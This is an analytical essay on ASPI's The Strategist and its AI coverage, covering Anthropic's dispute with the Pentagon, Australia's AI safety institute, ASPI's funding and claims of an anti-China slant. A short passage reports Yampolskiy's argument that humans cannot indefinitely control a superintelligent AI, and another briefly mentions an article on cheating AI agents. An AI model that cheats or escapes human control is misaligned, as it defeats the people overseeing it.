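David Wroe discusses the power of the AI companies themselves in *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry*, written for The Strategist in March 2026. The Pentagon had just imposed severe penalties on Anthropic, which wanted to rule out the use of its models for fully autonomous lethal strikes and domestic mass surveillance. Wroe now leads ASPI's AI program, which launched after the article was written. *Gods and demons*, a repost on Open Forum, gives Wroe's job as ASPI's director of strategic communications.

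Wroe argues that AI may soon help to build its own successors, so one company's small lead could grow until no rival could catch up. In Wroe's view, even a handful of dominant companies would hold too much power. Unlike a democratic state, which answers to all its people, companies answer mainly to investors and customers. Wroe concludes that governments must be more than customers and occasional regulators, and treats nationalisation as an option worth debating. Wroe also suggests new partnerships between companies and the state, but doesn't design one.

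The worry about concentrated power is reasonable, but this dispute is an awkward example of it because Anthropic was refusing to help a government watch its own citizens. If the state owned the company, nobody there could refuse in the same way, and people would have to rely on courts and legislatures for protection. Australia also has no frontier AI company to nationalise. If the United States nationalised its own, Australia would be dealing with models owned by the American government and could find access to them even harder to negotiate.

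### Extinction risk at the Sydney Dialogue

Strategist authors usually discuss AI catastrophe as a national-security problem, but the site sometimes covers the possibility of human extinction directly. *Debating AI armageddon at The Sydney Dialogue* (2025) reported on a discussion Wroe hosted on 4 December 2025 about "P(doom)", the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher known for warning about this risk, put it close to 100%.

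Yampolskiy argues that people can't control something much smarter than themselves indefinitely. Safety measures would have to work for every model, from every company, in every environment. Even a small risk builds up if it never goes away. A steady 1% chance of disaster each year, for example, adds up to about 63% over a century. But the argument depends on the risk persisting and on a single big mistake being fatal. If safety methods improved fast enough for the yearly risk to keep falling, the total could stay well below 100%.

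Daisy McGregor, who leads UK policy at Anthropic, was far more optimistic than in 2023, when models were improving in large jumps and governments had no expertise. Since then governments had begun testing models before release, and McGregor thought researchers could solve safety problems while companies developed the models. This is a reason to expect the risk to fall, but it doesn't answer Yampolskiy's main point, because government attention isn't a method for controlling a superintelligent system. McGregor accepted that the probability was above zero but gave no figure. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the view that development can continue safely.

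The article presents both sides fairly but does not address these gaps. It also repeats, without correction, McGregor's claim that developers began using post-training, the refinement of a model after its initial training, only in 2025. OpenAI used post-training to make ChatGPT in 2022, so McGregor may have meant newer and much more intensive forms.

Yampolskiy's figure is for the end of humanity, so it doesn't contradict the 10–20% that Good Ancestors' experts gave for loss of control. The experts estimated the chance of at least ten deaths or $20 million in costs within five years.

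### How Australia got its safety institute

A government may do what an article proposed without the article having changed its decision. This is possible even if officials read the site or write for it, or if an official document cites the article.

People were discussing the safety institute well before Sadler wrote about it in The Strategist. Australia signed the Seoul Declaration in May 2024, and in March 2025 AI experts called for an institute and an AI Act in an open letter. Sadler's article followed on 8 April. After the May election, Tim Ayres and Andrew Charlton took over AI policy from Ed Husic, the minister who had proposed mandatory rules. In late August, Good Ancestors (2025) raised the lack of an institute in a submission to the Department of Home Affairs, but acknowledged that Australia had already worked with other countries' institutes without having its own. Sadler and Freeman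 repeated the proposal in The Strategist on 10 September.

The government announced the institute on 25 November 2025. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Charlton tasked it with assessing new AI capabilities, advising on changes to the law and working with the international network. This is close to what Sadler had proposed, although Sadler preferred "security" to "safety" in the name.

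Other organisations had also wanted an institute. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, reported that the decision followed years of advocacy, and named the Business Council of Australia and the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering. It also quoted Sadler as a spokesperson for the campaign group Australians for AI Safety. The Lowy Institute had published an argument for an institute too. Even if Sadler did help persuade ministers, the charity's direct lobbying may have mattered more than the articles.

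Ayres and Charlton's announcement cites no article or think tank, but ministers' media releases rarely do. A citation is more likely to appear in committee reports or Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, so it is unclear whether an official source ever cited Sadler's article. The final report of the Senate's main AI inquiry can't have cited it, because the report came out before the article, in November 2024 (Australian Government, 2026).

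ASPI says ministerial advisers regularly put posts from The Strategist into briefing notes, which is some evidence that the site influences government in general. But ASPI has an interest in saying so and gives no examples involving AI. Most briefing notes are confidential, so outsiders can't easily check how often this happens or whether the minister agreed. The claim makes it plausible that someone in government read Sadler's article, but it doesn't show that anyone acted on it.

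Australia's AI safety institute has little money for its work. Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* reported a pledge of $29.9 million. Kate Chaney's *Supercharging our AI safety institute now could make all the difference* (2026), a summary on the independent MP's website, says the funding covers four years, which works out to about $7.5 million a year. According to the same page, the British institute has 16 times more funding, which got Britain early access to major models for testing. The ADM+S Centre's *Red warning light* says Singapore's institute gets about $11 million a year and Canada's about $50 million over five years. By July 2026 the Australian government was describing its institute as recently established.

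### Data centres, crisis planning and the new regulator

Government policy on data centres matches The Strategist's proposals more closely on some points than on others. In his speech *AI in Australia's interests* on 15 July 2026, Albanese argued that AI needs Australia's land and energy, and so "we can set the terms". Sadler and the co-author made nearly the same argument in 2025. In September, Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026) reported that the government wanted companies to train frontier models in Australia. On copyright, however, Albanese went against the March article and insisted that artists must control whether companies train on their work, and at what price.

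The government's interest has simpler explanations than The Strategist. Middleton (2026), in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time*, reports that AI companies had been asking for data-centre deals since at least early 2025, before the June article. The Lowy Institute also published a version of the leverage argument. Both March 2026 articles came out after the government released its own expectations, so they were partly reacting to existing policy.

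Middleton's long account of what shaped federal AI policy includes unions, the Productivity Commission, public opinion, American restrictions and a papal encyclical, but never mentions ASPI. This is useful evidence that the site didn't play a large role overall, but it is weak evidence about the site's influence on the safety institute, which Middleton covers in a single sentence.

Grundy and Sadler acknowledge that the National AI Plan of December 2025 had already committed the government to handling AI incidents within its existing crisis framework. Their article asked for a separate category and a dedicated plan two months later, so it also can't have prompted that commitment.

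In *AI in Australia's interests*, the media release accompanying the July speech, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton announced an Office of AI in the prime minister's department. The Office is to coordinate new mandatory standards, including a requirement that large data centres underwrite their own new power supply. Sadler and Freeman had complained that nobody was responsible for general-purpose AI. The Office may partly fix that, but they hadn't proposed such an office. Other parts of the government's program, such as the digital duty of care and privacy reforms that the Attorney-General's Department listed that month, are even less connected to these articles.

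The government came closest to the institute's proposals on 10 November 2026, when Albanese announced a regulator for frontier AI companies. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and report incidents quickly, or face significant penalties. Sadler and Freeman had recommended legal duties for developers fourteen months earlier, but the government's National AI Plan of December 2025 still left out Husic's mandatory rules. The Medicare breach happened between the plan and the announcement, and White describes the new obligations as the government's response to it.

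## Who pays for ASPI, and whether the site is slanted on China

Strategist authors often recommend policies to the Australian government, which provides most of ASPI's funding. Critics suspect that this money, along with smaller sums from foreign governments and arms companies, favours China hawks, who see China's government mainly as a threat and want firm policies to counter it. ASPI names its funders every year, so readers can check part of this themselves.

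### Where the money comes from

ASPI took in $14.3 million in 2024–25. Its annual report puts $2.98 million of that under federal agencies, but this includes almost $1 million that the Department of Defence paid for projects and training. Counting that as Defence money gives a clearer picture:

| Source | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Defence core funding, Canberra | 4.00 | 28.0% |
| Defence core funding, Washington office | 2.50 | 17.5% |
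| Defence projects and training | 0.99 | 6.9% |
| Other federal agencies | 1.99 | 13.9% |
| Overseas governments | 1.44 | 10.0% |
| Private companies | 1.11 | 7.8% |
| Civil society and universities | 0.67 | 4.7% |
| States, territories and one local council | 0.53 | 3.7% |
| Defence industry | 0.40 | 2.8% |
| Events, interest and other | 0.69 | 4.8% |

Defence supplied about 52% of ASPI's income, mostly as core funding for general operations. The rest of Defence's money included about $580,000 for air force workshops. The workshops give ASPI a reason to stay on good terms with the department, but the money for them doesn't pay for articles.

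ASPI's target for relying less on government is confusing. In its corporate plan, ASPI says 55% of its revenue comes from "non-government funding sources" and aims to raise this to 90% by 2028–29. But only about 20% of its 2024–25 income came from outside government. The 55% makes sense only if ASPI counted everything except Defence core funding, including grants from other departments and from foreign governments. On that definition, ASPI could reach 90% and still get most of its money from governments.

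The overseas governments on the list are all allies or partners of the United States. The US State Department paid about $792,000 for three projects, more than half of the overseas total, and the European Commission paid $416,000. If foreign money affects what ASPI publishes about China, it probably all pushes in the same direction. But ASPI's agreements with foreign funders give it control over content, and a think tank owned by the Australian government could hardly balance this funding with money from the Chinese government.

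Pearls and Irritations, a policy site founded by the former senior public servant John Menadue, has often run articles that stress ASPI's links to arms manufacturers. Menadue is a critic of Australia's alliance with the United States. Arms companies provide 2.8% of ASPI's income, which is unlikely to explain the views of the whole institute. Their money matters more to particular events, such as the 2025 ASPI Defence Conference, towards which Thales paid $150,000.

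### Payments linked to the site and to AI

Some smaller payments are more closely connected to The Strategist. The British High Commission paid $36,300 for a "Strategist compendium", probably *Full tilt*, a July 2024 collection about Britain's defence role in the Pacific, although ASPI doesn't match the payment to a title. If it was *Full tilt*, a foreign government paid to repackage commentary about itself, though it may not have paid for the original articles or chosen their authors.

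ASPI also counts Strategist articles as outputs of research projects it has agreed with Defence. It lists eleven articles under four of the six project themes and, judging by their titles, none is about AI. One reported that Defence had cancelled a satellite project and left industry "adrift", so an article on this list can criticise the department.

Another article, from 7 June 2025, carried a headline warning that a German win in Australia's frigate competition might harm relations with Japan. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, the Japanese bidder, had paid $25,000 towards ASPI's defence conference, held three days earlier. The sum is small and there is no sign that the company influenced the article, but readers would have benefited from knowing about the payment.

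The Office of National Intelligence, which assesses foreign developments for the government, paid $164,800 for the Critical Technology Tracker. The payment suggests official analysts find the Tracker useful. It may also encourage ASPI to keep measuring technology as a contest between countries, which is what an intelligence agency wants to know about. The agency seems much less able to change the rankings, because they come from a published method and a commercial database.

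The Human Rights Foundation gave $151,103 for research on the human rights implications of AI. The money probably went towards *The party's AI*, which covers that subject and came out five months after the financial year ended. The foundation campaigns against authoritarian governments, so it had more reason to fund a study of China than one of, say, Australian police. This may explain the choice of subject, but others can still repeat the study's image tests.

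The technology companies Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google and Oracle together paid $370,000, or 2.6% of ASPI's income. Amazon, Google and Oracle sell cloud computing, so they would benefit from the data centres that several Strategist authors want. But Sadler, who argued for them, doesn't work for ASPI. Wroe, an ASPI employee, was willing to consider nationalising AI companies in an article that a technology sponsor is unlikely to have asked for.

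The clearest conflict of interest involves Cisco, which put $100,000 of its funding toward a project on "high-risk ICT vendors" in the Asia-Pacific. In Australia that phrase usually means Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, which compete with Cisco. Cisco therefore had a commercial interest in the findings, though the research may still be sound.

DroneShield, which makes equipment that detects and jams drones, paid ASPI $30,000 for a corporate partnership. The Strategist contributor who wanted to prioritise jamming in the western Pacific was recommending the kind of product DroneShield sells. Nothing in ASPI's accounts connects the payment to the article.

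Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic funded ASPI in 2024–25. ASPI's AI and Security Program began after the period these accounts cover, and its first full year of funding probably won't appear in an annual report until late 2027.

### The Varghese review

In February 2024 the head of the prime minister's department asked Peter Varghese, a former head of the foreign affairs department, to review the roughly $40 million a year that the Commonwealth spends on outside strategic policy work. *Independent Review of Commonwealth funding for strategic policy work* (Varghese, 2024) starts from the view that governments make better policy when outsiders test their assumptions. Australia has too little philanthropy to support think tanks, so the government has to pay for much of that criticism.

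Varghese thought the government was getting mixed value. He thought the events and training were good, but the research varied in quality and sometimes strayed into opinion. Some people told him they knew what position an organisation would take on an issue before reading its work. About 29% of the money had come through grants awarded without competition. ASPI had not been evaluated since 2007, while two centres for American studies had each been evaluated four times.

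ASPI attracted more comments, both positive and negative, than any other institute. Varghese praised its analysis of the defence budget and its use of open sources to study the treatment of Uyghurs. His main criticism was of "op-ed overreach" by the previous executive director. The review doesn't name him, but he was Peter Jennings, who ran ASPI from 2012 to 2022. Varghese wrote that many opinion pieces rested on personal views instead of ASPI research, and that too many became partisan or personal. He also blamed the council for failing to step in.

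The review gives no examples of these pieces, so readers can't judge how partisan they were. The criticism came from consultations, while the written submissions were very positive. Varghese suspected that ASPI had encouraged many of those submissions, which is a fair reason to discount them, but people who speak to a reviewer in private may have their own grievances.

The Strategist would lose much of its content if every contributor had to meet the standard Varghese set for Jennings, because it publishes opinion, often by people who have done no research for ASPI. The standard makes more sense for an executive director, because readers assume the head of an institute is speaking for it.

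Justin Bassi, who succeeded Jennings, replied cautiously. In the annual report, he and ASPI's chair, Gai Brodtmann, accepted that there would be "some funding challenges" but said the review had validated the role of independent think tanks. ASPI depends on the defence minister's goodwill, so the polite tone is weak evidence of what Bassi thought. Varghese credited the current leadership with changing ASPI's approach.

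To make ASPI more independent, Varghese proposed a council of up to eight people. The defence minister would choose the chair and two members, the opposition leader would choose two, and the council itself could choose up to three. The council would also appoint the executive director, a power Varghese thought the minister held. The Australian Government (2024) agreed in principle but said the council would have to consult the minister. It described this as consistent with ASPI's existing constitution, so the reform may change very little about how the director is appointed.

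Varghese also recommended making donations to ASPI tax-deductible, which could help it raise more than the $1,050 in donations it received in 2024–25. The government only noted the recommendation and told ASPI to apply through the usual process.

The government did agree to stop paying for ASPI's Washington office, which opened with $5 million from Defence. One of the office's formal purposes was to influence American policy debates, and Varghese thought the Australian embassy should do that. His argument is sound, even though a former diplomat might be expected to prefer the embassy. A think tank with no institutional views would have trouble explaining which policy its office was promoting.

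Funding for ASPI's Washington office ended in June 2025. Defence raised the Canberra grant by $800,000 to $4.8 million for the following year, but ASPI's core funding still fell by about a quarter.

### Competing for the next grant

ASPI's core funding ends on 30 June 2027. Varghese recommended that think tanks then compete for five-year grants, and the Department of Defence (2026) opened a program for such grants on 4 September 2026. The department put the total at $59 million over five years, while the official grant page for the *Defence Strategic Policy Research Program* gives $58.3 million, or about $11.7 million a year for the whole sector. ASPI's present grant would take up 41% of that.

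Applications closed on 30 September, a week later than first planned. Commonwealth companies such as ASPI were eligible, and ASPI had a strong reason to apply, since its core grant equals a third of its 2024–25 income. But the grant page doesn't list applicants, so it is unclear whether ASPI applied. The government doesn't appear to have announced any winners by early December 2026. ASPI is not among the 2026 recipients of the Department of Defence's *Strategic Policy Grants Program*, a separate scheme for individual projects. That scheme funded 15 of 199 applications, and its applicants aren't publicly listed either.

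Applicants for the five-year grants must direct most of their organisation's ordinary work towards the government's research priorities, seen "through a Defence lens", so ASPI couldn't qualify on its AI program alone. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *2026-27 priorities for government funding of strategic policy research*, released in June, covers the broad areas of social cohesion, the Indo-Pacific, the economy, national defence and resilience. It doesn't mention China or AI by name, though "critical and emerging technology" would cover AI.

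Outside criticism is welcome under the priorities, but they also call for research that supports the government in maintaining its alliances. In *What are think tanks for?*, a podcast episode recorded in October 2026, Lim asked whether more criticism and more government direction are compatible. They probably are while the priorities stay this vague. The bigger risk is that applicants will avoid embarrassing the defence minister, who makes the final decision on each grant. That would push ASPI towards the China views of the government of the day, which may be softer than those of ASPI's analysts.

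### The "anti-China" charge

The best-known complaint about ASPI came from China. In November 2020 the Chinese embassy in Canberra gave Australian journalists a list of 14 grievances. One was that the government funded an "anti-China" think tank, which the embassy accused of spreading untrue reports about Xinjiang. The list didn't name the think tank, but it almost certainly meant ASPI. Beijing was not a neutral judge, because ASPI had been documenting its treatment of the Uyghurs.

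The complaint also made it awkward for any Australian government to cut ASPI's funding, since a cut could look like a concession. Varghese did not accept that ASPI should lose funding for being seen as anti-China, and he called it dangerous to close a think tank over its opinions. He also regretted the previous government's decision to stop funding China Matters, a more dovish think tank that favoured engagement with Beijing and later closed.

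Some Australian critics make a more moderate argument. The economist James Laurenceson, longtime director of the Australia-China Relations Institute in Sydney, has argued that Australian debate exaggerates the threat from China and undervalues the relationship. His institute has also had funding problems. It started with a donation from Huang Xiangmo, a Chinese businessman whom Australia later barred from returning. Huang's donation and ASPI's funding from Defence don't show which institute is right about China.

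ASPI has also been accused of partisanship. Jennings once worked in the office of the Liberal prime minister John Howard, and both Bassi and Wroe worked for the Liberal foreign minister Marise Payne, but Brodtmann is a former Labor MP. ASPI's work can help the opposition. In the media release *Finance and ASPI expose Marles's Defence funding spin* (2026), the Liberal senator James Paterson used an "authoritative" ASPI report to attack the defence minister, Richard Marles. Marles had claimed $53 billion in extra defence spending over a decade, but ASPI found $35 billion.

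Paterson had a political reason to praise the report, but according to the release, the Department of Finance confirmed ASPI's finding. ASPI's job is to check a government's figures. It would be stronger evidence of partisanship if ASPI had been less critical of Liberal budgets.

ASPI defends itself mostly on process. In its statement to the Senate, it emphasised that its charter requires it to be non-partisan and that it is one of the few think tanks to disclose all its funding. This is a good answer to the suspicion of hidden sponsors, but it doesn't address the possibility that an institute hires and publishes people who already agree about China, which could happen without any funder asking.

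### How the AI articles treat China

China comes up more than any other adversary in the site's better-known articles on AI. Authors discuss it as a possible military enemy, a sponsor of hackers and a state that uses AI for repression. These are serious problems that an Australian security site would be expected to cover.

The Strategist also publishes criticism of other countries, so it doesn't simply take America's side against China. The article on Lavender was about Israel, and several authors worry about how Washington treats AI companies and their foreign users.

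The site also publishes some dissent about China. Turillazzi considered how Australia's own systems might look from Beijing, and the article on cheating agents didn't single out Chinese models as worse than American ones. Grundy and Sadler even treated China as an example to follow in their article on crisis planning.

Articles that treat China as a partner are much harder to find. Sadler and Freeman came closest when they called for diplomacy to slow the AI race. They and Grundy wrote for Good Ancestors, while ASPI's own analysts wrote the articles on Chinese hacking and repression. None of the site's prominent AI articles argues that the danger from China is overstated or that Australian and Chinese researchers should work together on safety. The archive is large, so there may well be exceptions.

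The Strategist seems to lean hawkish on China, mainly in what its writers take for granted. The lean probably has more to do with who works at ASPI and who chooses to write for it than with any sponsor, since the payments most closely tied to AI are small and the articles often conflict with the funders' interests. This judgment is based on prominent articles, which may be more combative than the rest. A better test would be to have readers with different views on China rate a random sample of AI articles from The Strategist and The Interpreter, with the names removed.
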